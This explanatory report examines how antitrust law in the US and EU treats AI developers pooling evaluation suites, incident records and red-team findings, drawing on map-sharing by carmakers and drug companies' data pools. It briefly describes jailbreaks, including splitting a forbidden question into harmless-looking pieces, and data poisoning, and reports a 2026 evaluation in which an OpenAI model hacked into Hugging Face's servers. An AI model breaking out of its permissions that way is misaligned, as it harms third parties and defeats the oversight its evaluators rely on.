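# Pooling safety assets among competing AI developers: evaluation suites, incident databases and red-team findings

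## What AI developers could pool, and how competition law judges it

In a safety pool, competing firms each contribute something that makes their products safer, and all of them may use what the others contribute. In artificial intelligence, the likely members are the frontier developers, the few companies (including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies compete for customers, staff and a technical lead. Each has tests, records of failures and knowledge of attacks from work on its own models. Much of this would help the others, because models built in similar ways tend to fail in similar ways.

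Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits how far AI developers may cooperate, because it starts from the idea that rivals should make their commercial decisions separately. Lawyers accept a good deal of joint research as precompetitive, meaning that rivals agree to share the results because they do not compete on them. Whether AI safety work counts as precompetitive depends on what the companies share.

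### Tests, incidents and attacks

An evaluation suite is a set of tests, with scoring rules, that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. A suite for biological risk might contain a few hundred questions about growing and handling dangerous pathogens, answers written by specialists, and a score above which the developer adds safeguards before release. A rival that receives the suite saves the months of work and specialists' fees that went into it. It can also use the suite to check its own testing. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing catches blind spots peculiar to one company. Sharing exposes the owner to risks beyond the financial loss. Once the questions circulate, a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or accidentally, and a good score no longer means much. A competitor can also infer from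 the choice of questions which capabilities the owner fears its next model may have.

An incident database is a structured record of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. In 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites the episode as a reason for governments to test models earlier. A useful database entry would give the task, the model's permissions, the barrier that failed and how long it took someone to notice. Another developer running similar tests could check its own barriers the same day. But the entry would also be a written admission by OpenAI, of interest to regulators, plaintiffs and customers, and would describe how the company runs its internal systems. Companies are strongly tempted to free-ride, or take from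 the pool without contributing, because they learn nothing new by reporting their own accidents.

A red-team finding is a weakness that people or programs discover by attacking a model or its safeguards. The standard example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it normally refuses, perhaps by splitting a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include most of the large American developers. It counts jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in training data) among the weaknesses worth sharing, according to a filing by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. A rival that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model within minutes and start on a repair. If the developer sharing the jailbreak has not yet fixed the flaw, it gives rivals a working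 attack on its own product, along with some hints about how its safeguards work. Red-team findings also go out of date quickly, which matters because most of the legal procedures described below are slow.

Felstead's list of possible collaborations also includes pooled computing power, jointly built test models and agreements to pause development. A pause is an agreement about output, which courts treat far more harshly than the sharing of information such as tests, incident records and red-team attacks.

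### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The core American statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose first section outlaws "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as covering only unreasonable restraints, so a plaintiff must show an agreement between separate firms and an unreasonable restraint that results from it. A developer that publishes its evaluation suite on its own initiative has made no such agreement, but members of a pool with written rules have, so the remaining question is whether their agreement unreasonably restrains trade.

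Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output are per se illegal, which means a court condemns them without considering their effects or the reasons for them. Felstead gives examples that a safety-minded executive might propose. Two developers could agree on a minimum price for their safest models, so that both can fund the research behind them. Or one could take business customers and the other consumers, to avoid duplicated effort. Either plan risks being treated as per se illegal, even if its proponents are sincere.

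Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in the relevant market. The defendants must then offer a procompetitive reason for it. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

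If developers shared a collection of jailbreaks, a plaintiff might argue that members will stop paying for their own red teams, weakening competition over safety. The members would answer that each of them now sells a more robust product. The plaintiff would then ask why they had to talk to each other when an outside body could have gathered the attacks and passed them on. Felstead generally expects the developers to win such cases, since cross-testing, shared incident reports and jointly built models seem unlikely to raise serious concerns, and most would probably survive the rule of reason if challenged.

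That forecast holds only if the members do no more than share. If they also agree to keep any model that fails the common suite off the market, they have agreed to limit output. Felstead examines a version of this from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor and pauses certain work when any developer's model fails. The separate contracts do not solve the problem, because one company's failed test still halts another company's product. The defendants could cite the independent auditor and objective tests to argue for the rule of reason, but that argument might fail. A pool that circulates the suite and lets each member decide alone how to respond to a bad score avoids this problem.

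Membership rules also carry legal risk. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a consortium of more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model to find software flaws. Writing about the project in 2026, Madhavi Singh warned that a court could see a closed consortium as a group boycott. Members can secure their products before excluded rivals can. A small AI developer could make the same complaint if it were shut out of a pool of attacks that also work on its model.

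In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private companies and individuals, who bring most antitrust suits. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times its proven loss (treble damages).

### A jailbreak and a release date

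Competitors can break the law by exchanging information, even if they make no deal on prices. The theory is that firms compete less fiercely when they know each other's plans, and that the agreement to exchange is itself the restraint. Singh reports that the Justice Department has stated this position clearly. The exchange can also serve as evidence of another offence. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), parallel behaviour by rivals does not by itself amount to an agreement, so a plaintiff who suspects a cartel needs further evidence, and private contact about future plans is an obvious candidate. If three developers raised their prices in the same month, and their staff had been meeting every week to discuss safety, the plaintiff's lawyers would ask for the minutes of those meetings.

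In the first of two hypothetical exchanges between the same two developers, a researcher at one company sends a counterpart at the other a jailbreak prompt. The second company finds that the prompt works on its own model and fixes the flaw. It has learned nothing about when the first company will launch its next model or what it will charge, and it has as much reason as before to release its own next model quickly. Customers of both companies end up with better products.

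In the second exchange, the researcher mentions that their company's next model will come out in March. The other company had planned to rush out a release in January for fear of being late. Now it can wait and keep charging the old price. Neither company has promised anything, but customers have lost two months of competition. Felstead lists projected release dates and pricing plans among the kinds of information that let rivals coordinate tacitly.

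Safety records tend to mix safety information with commercially sensitive information. A jailbreak report may name an unreleased model, and an incident entry may show that a company was testing an agent for a market it has not yet entered. Evaluation scores from a model still in training describe a future product. Felstead notes that a competitor given access to a non-public model may be able to infer market-sensitive facts from it, and according to a March 2026 article in Lawfare, the law is less certain for pre-release models and proprietary safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only publicly released models when they evaluated each other's systems in 2025, a limit that the International Center for Law & Economics connects with antitrust concerns. The risk in a pool therefore depends a good deal on which data fields it includes. It is fairly safe to share the text of an attack, the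 type of safeguard it defeated and the repair that worked, but not model names, launch dates or customer names. For most purposes, a rival can fix its own model without those details.

Developers could keep the fields apart by using a custodian, a third party that holds members' data and shows no member another's raw records. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026), Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC who firmly believes in the benefits of collaboration, recommends treating independent administrators, anonymisation, aggregation and access controls as signs that an exchange deserves less suspicion. The attorneys general of 11 states, including California and New York, and the District of Columbia are more cautious. In a joint comment to the federal agencies, which the law firm Wiley Rein summarised in *State Attorneys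 General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), they argued that an exchange can be a violation on its own in some circumstances. They would treat an intermediary, or the use of old or aggregated data, as relevant but not decisive. A custodian therefore lowers the legal risk for AI developers but does not remove it.

### Why a public-safety defence failed

Developers who pool safety assets will want to defend the arrangement on safety grounds. The leading case on that defence is the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The Society's code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work that endangered the public. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic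 policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and that a trade could not ask judges to decide otherwise for its own industry.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies the ruling to AI and concludes that courts are unlikely to entertain the claim that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry. Just Security observes that public-safety justifications do badly even under the rule of reason. This is because courts applying that rule count only benefits to competition, such as a better product, a lower cost or an easier path for new entrants, and greater safety is not in itself such a benefit.

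The ruling is less threatening to these pools than it sounds. The engineers had suppressed price competition and needed safety to excuse it. Developers who share jailbreaks are not obviously suppressing any competition, and they can defend the exchange on ordinary antitrust grounds, because a model that resists attack is a better model and a shared test spares a small company the cost of writing its own. The ruling becomes a problem when the members go on to agree that nobody will release a model, or that everybody will release later. They would then have to argue, much as the engineers did, that less competition is safer.

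Felstead sees one way to distinguish the case, which is that the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. A court might therefore be more willing to accept pauses that follow from monitored tests. No court has ruled on the point, and a company would have to litigate for years to find out. One antitrust specialist whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to offsetting lost competition with safety benefits at all. The specialist thought *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids it, and feared that other social goals would soon be used to justify lost competition too.

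### Ways to lower the risk

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan the company describes. The department may answer that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even after a favorable answer, it can change its mind. When Felstead wrote in late 2025, no frontier developer appeared to have asked for a letter about safety collaboration, possibly because a refusal to say would leave the companies worse off than not asking. The FTC offers a similar service, the advisory opinion, which it can also withdraw later.

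Both procedures often take months, according to Just Security, which is too slow when developers need to respond to a working jailbreak within a week. The delay matters less for a standing pool, whose members could describe its rules once, get a letter, and then run the pool for years. The department can also act faster. According to Singh, it issued several expedited letters during the COVID-19 pandemic to medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medication.

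Congress gave joint ventures firmer protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began in 1984 as a law on joint research and took its present name in 1993. The Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. Qualifying activities include systematic study, experimental testing, and the "collection, exchange, and analysis of research or production information". Felstead reads this as covering the joint design of red-teaming protocols and the exchange of technical benchmarks. An incident database seems to fit the quoted phrase reasonably well, though no court has said so. The Act treats organisations that develop technical standards similarly.

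The members can also notify the Justice Department and the FTC of the venture within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notice names the parties and describes the venture's nature and objectives. Filing it limits a plaintiff who later wins to the loss it actually suffered, instead of three times that amount. Members who successfully defend a suit can sometimes recover their lawyers' fees. These protections are not immunity, and a venture that harms competition on balance will still lose in court.

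The Act's exclusions quite closely follow the distinction between sharing a jailbreak and sharing a release date. The Act does not protect exchanges about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution unless the venture reasonably requires them. It also does not protect agreements to divide markets or, with limited exceptions, agreements that restrict how a member markets or provides its products, so it would not protect a joint pause. The rule-of-reason clause covers making or performing "a contract to carry out a joint venture", and Just Security doubts that formal contracts suit fast-moving research, where an engineer at one company may just want to call an engineer at another. A pool of evaluation suites or incident records with a custodian and written rules would easily meet the contract requirement, but informal calls between red teams would be hard to fit within it.

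Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give developers more room than the public debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. But Just Security reports that company lawyers remain too unsure of the law to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies. The article's writers have a stake in this finding because they helped develop the proposal behind a bill, introduced in July 2026, that would exempt some AI security collaboration from antitrust law, modeled on a 2015 cybersecurity law. Still, developers have been asking for clarity since at least 2023, when Anthropic urged regulators to issue guidance on which forms of safety coordination the law permits.

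### Guidelines withdrawn and not yet replaced

Until recently American companies had general guidance, the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC published in 2000 to explain how they would analyse joint projects. The guidelines contained safe harbours, conditions under which the agencies would presume a project lawful. One applied where the members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, and another where at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for a joint one. Felstead doubts that either would have helped the frontier developers, who are large and have few comparable rivals. These developers had more use for the agencies' promise to apply the rule of reason to any restraint reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project, even if the restraint would be per se illegal on its own.

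The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. In a statement quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, they said the guidelines failed to address "rapidly changing technologies such as artificial intelligence". They kept a 2014 policy statement that supports sharing cybersecurity information, but the Institute points out that it deals with items such as threat signatures and internet addresses and does not adequately cover jailbreaks or data poisoning.

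On 23 February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance. The Justice Department said the work would build on the 2000 text, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. The comment period was due to close on 24 April but ran until late May, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). Abbott asked the agencies to say that they will ordinarily leave alone joint work on testing methods, red-teaming protocols and incident-report categories. The assurance Abbott proposed would not cover agreements on price or output, or needless exchanges of sensitive data. The state attorneys general opposed industry-specific exceptions and bright-line safe harbours for information exchange.

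The outcome was still open when Wiley Rein wrote in August. In September, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The same month, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them agree on limits to AI development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

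In mid-November, the specialists whom the Chamber of Commerce consulted were still hoping for guidance. Most opposed a statutory exemption and said that guidance or a business review letter would help. The Chamber had asked them about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, a much harder case than a pool of test questions, so a pool would probably meet less trouble than their caution suggests. New guidance would still not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

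### The European Union

A pool with members or customers in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between firms that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A restriction by object resembles a per se offence in that the European Commission need not prove any effect on the market, but it can still be exempted under Article 101(3). To qualify, an agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions, and not eliminate competition. The "technical progress" criterion offers a more promising defence for safety research than anything in the Sherman Act, although the companies bear the burden of proof.

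Under the information exchange chapter of the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an exchange about future prices or quantities can be a restriction by object. One company's disclosure may be enough if a rival accepts it and stays active in the market, because the Commission presumes that the rival takes account of what it heard. A developer that inadvertently reveals a launch plan at a safety meeting may therefore implicate every competitor present who does not openly object. The guidelines also cover exchanges through a third party, so a custodian has to control both what it receives and what it shares.

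Regulation 2023/1066, a block exemption, clears a whole class of joint research agreements in advance. Felstead quotes its reasoning that cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the parties contribute complementary skills or assets. All parties must have full access to the final results. Competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent when they sign, and they lose the exemption if they fix prices, limit output or bar each other from independent research in unrelated fields. Several frontier developers together could well exceed 25 per cent. That alone would not make their agreement unlawful, but they would have to justify it individually under Article 101(3). Since 2004 companies have had to make that assessment themselves, without notifying the Commission for clearance.

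## Carmakers' shared maps and road-hazard data

Rival carmakers have worked within these rules for more than a decade. Their best-known pool is HERE, a mapping company that Audi, BMW and Daimler (now Mercedes-Benz) bought from Nokia in 2015. The three compete for largely the same luxury-car buyers, and the European Commission later found that their groups had colluded over emission controls. They cooperated openly on maps, however, with the approval of competition authorities in Europe, Asia and the United States.

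### Why three rivals bought a map

HERE goes back to Karlin & Collins, whose kiosks printed driving directions around San Francisco Bay and which became Navigation Technologies in 1987. It took the name NAVTEQ in 2004, and by 2011 it formed the core of Nokia's location business, according to a company history by HERE Technologies (2026). Glies (2015) reported for BMW in *The future is HERE* that by 2015 its maps were in four out of five new cars with built-in navigation sold in Europe and North America. Carmakers expected to need HERE even more for automated driving. An automated car checks what its sensors detect against a high-definition map, which records lanes and other road features to within centimetres.

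Nokia put the business up for sale in April 2015. The three carmakers feared that another buyer would charge them too much for the licence, according to IFLR1000's *Audi, BMW and Daimler €2.8 billion acquisition of Here from Nokia* (2015). They also presented the purchase as a counterweight to Google and Apple, which were both investing heavily in self-driving software, as DW's *Nokia sells its maps division* (2015) reported. A carmaker that had to get its map from Google would depend on a company that might soon compete with it.

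The deal Nokia announced in August valued HERE at €2.8 billion. Audi, BMW and Daimler paid €2.55 billion when the sale closed on 4 December, according to Shah (2015) in *Audi, BMW, and Daimler completes acquisition of Nokia’s Here mapping tech*. Each took an equal stake, and none sought a majority. BMW Group (2015) promised that HERE would stay open to all customers, including other carmakers, and that the owners would not interfere in its operations.

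### How the competition authorities judged it

Lorenzetti (2015) reported in *BMW, Audi, Mercedes get green light to buy Nokia’s maps* that the Federal Trade Commission cleared the purchase in early September. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, gave its reasons in more detail. It asked whether the new owners could shut rivals out of the market, either by denying HERE's maps to other carmakers or by leaving TomTom, HERE's Dutch competitor, with too few carmakers to sell to.

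In *BMW, Daimler and Audi can aquire Nokia's HERE mapping service*, the Bundeskartellamt ruled out serious harm to other carmakers or to TomTom. Other carmakers could still buy from TomTom and would probably want to keep that choice open. TomTom had little to lose because it had done little business with the three buyers. Google also had a digital map of all of Europe, but the authority did not count it as a potential supplier to carmakers because it was developing its own autonomous vehicles.

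This reasoning slightly weakens the buyers' case for the purchase. If TomTom was a good enough alternative to protect other carmakers from HERE's owners, it would also have given Audi, BMW and Daimler some protection from whoever else bought HERE. Nobody knows what another owner would have charged, but the three carmakers may still have been right to worry, since two suppliers offer little choice and a carmaker cannot quickly change the map its driver-assistance system depends on.

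The Bundeskartellamt did not decide whether the three carmakers would control HERE jointly. Joint control would have sent the case to the European Commission because of the companies' turnover, so it cleared the deal on the condition that it had jurisdiction. Glies wrote after the closing that the three had not acquired joint control. They had also separated their roles as customers, suppliers and investors, and HERE's supervisory board would include independent members alongside the owners' representatives.

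An AI testing company owned by several frontier developers would face the same two questions, about foreclosure and control. The risk of foreclosure would depend heavily on whether a second company sold comparable tests. If regulators or large customers insisted on one suite, rival developers would have no alternative supplier, as rival carmakers had in TomTom.

### From an icy bridge to a warning in another make of car

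The system the carmakers described in 2015 uses sensors that modern cars already carry. For example, if a car's anti-lock brakes activate on a bridge while its thermometer shows two degrees below freezing, the car transmits the place, the time and both readings, without details that identify the car or its driver. HERE compares the report with others from the same bridge. A single brake activation may only mean that somebody braked late, but several within a few minutes, in freezing weather and from different makes of car, suggest ice. HERE then warns its customers, whose cars can alert drivers before they reach the bridge.

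Permanent changes to the road are shared in much the same way. A car's camera reads a speed-limit sign that does not match the map, other cars report the same sign, and HERE corrects the map for everyone. BMW Group said that all HERE customers were to benefit, so a carmaker that contributed no data would still receive the corrections. It would pay for a licence, so it would not quite be free-riding. Such a fee lets a pool admit members with little data to offer, which would also suit a small AI developer with no red team.

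The carmakers shared data but not the services they built on the map. BMW Group wrote that all manufacturers could use the "shared raw data" to offer their own services under their own brands. One make might show an icon when its driver approaches an icy bridge, while another slows the car. Buyers can compare the two systems, so the companies still have a reason to improve them. HERE collects and merges the data as a custodian would, but the phrase "shared raw data" suggests that the owners did not insist on keeping their records hidden from each other.

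It is less clear how much data the owners supplied. They had more than two million connected cars on the road when the deal closed, but Glies described them as still "evaluating the benefit" of giving HERE the sensor data. HERE Technologies' announcement, *Backed by new shareholders, HERE to accelerate deployment of real-time maps*, was equally tentative. The three had therefore bought the company before deciding whether to share their data with it. HERE could manage without that data for a time, since it already drew on more than 80,000 sources and received billions of location readings a day.

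Later figures mostly cover vehicles that receive map data. HERE Technologies reported that more than 53 million vehicles used its maps for driver assistance or automated driving by January 2025. That is good evidence that carmakers wanted the map, but outsiders can't tell from it how many of those vehicles send data back.

### New owners and many more customers

The three carmakers wanted other investors. Intel bought 15 per cent of HERE from them, according to HERE Technologies' *Intel is HERE’s new investor and partner on autonomous cars* (2017). The Chinese mapmaker NavInfo, the internet company Tencent and the Singaporean state fund GIC planned to buy another 10 per cent jointly. The Bundeskartellamt cleared both purchases and again expected no harm to other carmakers.

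The United States then blocked the Asian investors on national security grounds, as Caixin Global (2017) reported. NavInfo and HERE still went ahead with a joint venture in China, which was operating by late September, according to HERE Technologies' *HERE expands into China; provides update on shareholders* (2017). This commercial agreement gave HERE the access to China it had hoped to gain partly through new shareholders. An AI pool with foreign members could also face national security objections, even after a competition authority has approved it.

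The car-parts makers Bosch and Continental also bought indirect stakes from the three carmakers, with Bosch taking 5 per cent, according to MarkLines' *Bosch and Continental to acquire stakes in HERE Technologies*. In 2020 the Japanese companies Mitsubishi Corporation and NTT together bought 30 per cent. HERE Technologies (2020) then listed nine direct and indirect shareholders, the ninth being the electronics company Pioneer, and the company's current list names the same nine. BMW is still represented on the supervisory board, which its head of group controlling joined in July 2026, according to HERE Technologies' *Mark Lederle*.

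Only three of HERE's nine investors make cars, and those three originally bought the company. Other carmakers are customers. Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars carry HERE's map content, and Hyundai's software subsidiary expanded its agreement with the company in January, HERE Technologies (2026) announced. The ten largest Chinese car exporters of 2025 were also customers, according to HERE Technologies (2026). A licence lets these companies use the map without investing alongside three German competitors.

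TomTom has also stayed in the market, as the Bundeskartellamt expected, but in mid-2025 it was cutting 300 of its 3,600 jobs, according to newmobility.news' *Dutch navigation specialist TomTom cuts 300 jobs 'for AI future'* (2025). That April it had won the business of Smart, a brand that Mercedes-Benz owns jointly with the Chinese group Geely. Smart could evidently still buy its maps from TomTom even though Mercedes-Benz is also one of HERE's owners.

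HERE has been an unimpressive investment. When its long-serving chief executive Edzard Overbeek resigned, Hammerschmidt wrote in *Here Technologies CEO resigns* that the venture had lacked the momentum to keep up with the American technology giants. BMW holds its stake through a holding company named THERE. According to BMW Group, its share of THERE's results was a loss of €77 million in 2023, when it also recorded a fall in HERE's value. BMW Group's latest accounts report a loss of €3 million for 2024 and a profit of €15 million for 2025. BMW earned €10.2 billion before tax in 2025, so its stake in HERE hardly affects its profits.

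HERE's commercial prospects look better than that history. An extract from a report by the research firm Counterpoint (2025), which HERE distributes, puts HERE's order book at €4.4 billion at the end of 2024. The figure comes from HERE, and orders are not yet revenue, but HERE would struggle to win them if carmakers distrusted its map because of the company's owners.

The map seems to have spread mainly through licensing, even among HERE's owners. BMW, for example, signed up as a customer for lane-level data in its future models, partly to meet European rules on speed assistance, according to HERE Technologies' *KI-gestütztes Kartensystem für automatisiertes Fahren und verbesserte Verkehrssicherheit* (2025). Joint ownership had a more limited use. It kept HERE from a buyer who might have restricted access to the map, and dividing the shares made it easier for outsiders to trust that no single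 carmaker was in charge. AI developers who only want a common test could get it more cheaply by contract. They would have a reason to buy the testing company together if one of them, or a large technology company, were about to buy it alone.

### Japan drew the line first

Japanese companies took a more deliberate approach. Carmakers and mapmakers founded Dynamic Map Platform in 2016, with state backing, to build one high-definition map of the country's main roads. Its planners decided at the start which work the companies would do together and which separately.

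Nakajo (2018), of the University of Tokyo, described the map as four layers that change at different speeds. The bottom layer is static and contains the road surface and lanes. The second contains roadworks and traffic restrictions, the third contains accidents and congestion, and the top layer contains the positions of nearby vehicles and pedestrians and the state of the traffic lights. Features that many carmakers use belong to a "collaborative area", and those that a carmaker designs for itself belong to a "competitive area".

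The company applied a similar division to mapmaking. Survey vehicles scan the road and record millions of measured points. Technicians correct the positions, then turn the points into features such as lane lines. In slides, Inahata, the company's president, puts the resulting three-dimensional map data in the cooperative domain. Carmakers compete over what they add for their own automated-driving systems. If ten companies each scanned the same motorway, they would spend ten times the money to record the same lane lines, and no driver would choose a car because its maker had done its own scanning.

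Nakajima (2017), in *An Introduction to Dynamic Map Platform Co., Ltd*, expected Japan's ten major carmakers to look to the company for their maps. By late 2020 its map covered 31,000 kilometres of road in Japan (Inahata, 2020). Dynamic Map Platform reports that it has since grown to about 300 staff, with group companies in the United States, Germany, South Korea and the Middle East.

Pooling data from customers' cars came later and more slowly, much as it did at HERE. In March 2020 a Toyota research company, TRI-AD (2020), announced a trial that would use images and other data from vehicle sensors to detect changes to the lanes. Four years after the founding, this was still only a proof of concept. Both companies found it easier to finance a shared map than to organise a steady flow of data from competing fleets.

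AI developers would probably benefit most from copying the carmakers' early agreement on what to share and what to compete on. They could cooperate on writing biology questions and checking the answers, and compete on the safeguards each developer builds after a bad score. The line is harder to draw for AI because a developer with better tests may learn something about its model that helps it build the next one, whereas a good set of lane lines gives no carmaker an edge.

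### Hazard warnings without a shared company

A third arrangement, Data for Road Safety, exchanges only the kinds of warning that a 2013 EU regulation covers, such as a slippery road or a driver going the wrong way. It has no jointly owned company and no common map to sell. It grew out of a task force that European transport ministers set up, and carmakers, their suppliers, road authorities and map companies launched it in October 2020. They signed a five-year contract, according to Fleet.ie's *Data for Road Safety moves from ‘Proof of Concept’ to long-term deployment*.

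The contract has three main principles, which Czepinsky set out in a presentation. Members pay each other nothing for the data. Anyone who receives something must also give something. And members may use the data only to produce safety warnings, because they regard every other use as commercial. If BMW reports an icy bridge, Ford may warn its drivers about the ice but may not use BMW's data to improve a traffic service it sells.

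The members exchange warnings through what Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating organisation, calls a "decentralised data collaboration architecture", in which no central body holds all the records. Members therefore do not have to trust one custodian with everything, but each recipient has to keep to the agreed purpose when it uses the data on its own systems. A breach could be hard to spot, because once a company has merged another firm's warnings into its own traffic data, an outsider cannot easily tell which product those warnings improved.

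Ford and Volvo, which own no part of HERE, take part in the exchange alongside BMW, Mercedes-Benz and HERE itself, according to HERE Technologies. The Swedish Transport Administration, a public body, signed the contract on the same reciprocal terms, the transport network ERTICO reported.

HERE's membership shows why the rule on use matters, since HERE's business is selling road information. Drivers gain if every car near the bridge gets the warning, but a company that charges for warnings gains from having some that its competitors lack. A study for CEDR, an association of European road authorities, found a similar tension between the authorities' wish for open data and the commercial interests of the firms that supply it. The members of Data for Road Safety have dealt with the problem by limiting the free exchange to a short list of dangers, which leaves the rest of the business unaffected.

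The same terms would suit red-team findings fairly well. A jailbreak, like a patch of ice, is urgent, easy to describe, and useful to competitors for only a short time. A developer that had to contribute attacks in order to receive them could not free-ride completely, although it might share only its least interesting ones. Restricting the findings to safety use would also help with the antitrust problem, because members would promise not to use each other's reports to plan products.

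### Where the comparison with AI tests breaks down

High-definition maps and AI evaluation suites are both expensive to build but cheap to supply to additional customers. A map requires surveying thousands of kilometres of road, and a suite requires paying specialists to write and check hundreds of difficult questions. Both also need constant updating, because roads change and old tests become too easy for new models. Companies therefore have good reason to pay for one map or suite together instead of building several.

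But HERE can improve every customer's car by loading the whole map into it, while test questions are spoiled if the AI model being tested has already been exposed to them. A company that supplied AI tests the way HERE supplies maps would therefore have to keep some of them secret from its own customers. It could run the tests itself and return only the results, but it would need access to unreleased models to do this before a launch, whereas HERE never needed to drive its customers' prototypes.

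The carmakers also had less to fear from the data they shared. A report of ice on a bridge does not suggest that BMW's brakes are bad, and no regulator will open an investigation because of it. The crash records that carmakers pool elsewhere are more awkward for them, and an AI incident report or jailbreak is more awkward still, since it describes a failure of the contributor's own product. Yet HERE's owners were still weighing the benefits of sharing even road-condition data after they had paid €2.55 billion for the company. AI developers would probably need a firmer obligation to contribute, written into the agreement before any money changed hands.

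## Drug companies' pools of genetic, toxicology and compound data

In a European project called eTOX, 13 drug companies pooled old laboratory reports on how their experimental compounds had harmed rats, dogs and monkeys. These reports are sensitive because they usually identify the compound. A drug company's main assets are its knowledge of particular molecules and of what they do in the body, according to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012). A rival that learns either can start work on something similar.

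An earlier pool, the SNP Consortium, had avoided that risk by paying outside scientists to produce new data, which it then gave away. The eTOX companies deposited existing reports with a custodian that kept the sensitive parts hidden. In a later project, MELLODDY, ten companies trained a shared model while keeping their data on their own computers.

### A genetic map for everyone

Any two people's DNA is almost identical, but at certain positions one person may have the chemical letter A where another has C. Geneticists call such a position a single nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP. In the 1990s they hoped that SNPs would help them find the genes behind common diseases and predict how patients would respond to a drug. The Consortium estimated that they needed a map of between 60,000 and 600,000 SNPs.

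Several companies planned to own such data. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories said it would invest up to $45 million in the French company Genset, which would build private SNP databases and patent the promising variants (Sturdy, 2025, *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*). The large drugmakers feared having to negotiate a thicket of patents before they could sell anything. Merck had already responded to a similar threat in 1994, when it committed an initial $10 million to university scientists who would publish fragments of gene sequence before biotechnology firms could claim them.

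The SNP Consortium, launched in April 1999, applied Merck's approach to SNPs and split the cost among its funders. Its *Program Summary* (1999) lists ten founding companies: AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham. Each promised $3 million over two years. The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, added $14 million, bringing the budget to $44 million. Russo reported in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* that the charity's money helped attract the companies, none of which could expect much direct or immediate profit. IBM and Motorola joined later.

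The companies left the laboratory work to research institutions. Three centres (the Whitehead Institute, Washington University and the Sanger Centre) compared DNA from 24 people of varied ancestry to look for differences. Stanford University worked out where some of the SNPs lay on the genome, and Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory managed the data. The centres had quarterly targets, and the Consortium could move work away from one that missed them. Members could not withdraw unless the project underperformed.

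The Consortium's target was 300,000 SNPs in two years, at least half of them with a known position. *Openness as infrastructure* reports that 1.4 million had been released by the end of 2001 and 1.8 million in the end, for a little over $50 million. The Consortium shares credit for the 1.4 million with the publicly funded sequencing of the human genome. The 1.42 million SNPs in *A map of human genome sequence variation* (International SNP Map Working Group, 2001) came mainly from these two projects. Even a third of that total would have exceeded the target.

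### Patent applications the Consortium meant to give up

The Consortium waited to publish each SNP until it knew the SNP's position. Publishing as soon as a centre found the SNP could have blocked later claims to it, because a company cannot patent what somebody else has already published. But a rival could have combined an unmapped SNP with private data and patented the combination. Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, points out that waiting also kept competitors from knowing which SNPs were still worth patenting.

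But during the wait, somebody else might find the same SNP and claim it. To secure an early official date, the Consortium filed provisional patent applications on its new SNPs in bundles, quarterly at first and later monthly. It planned to turn these into full applications, then convert them into statutory invention registrations once the SNPs were mapped and ready for release. Under this American procedure, the patent office published an application without examining it, and the applicant gave up the right to a patent.

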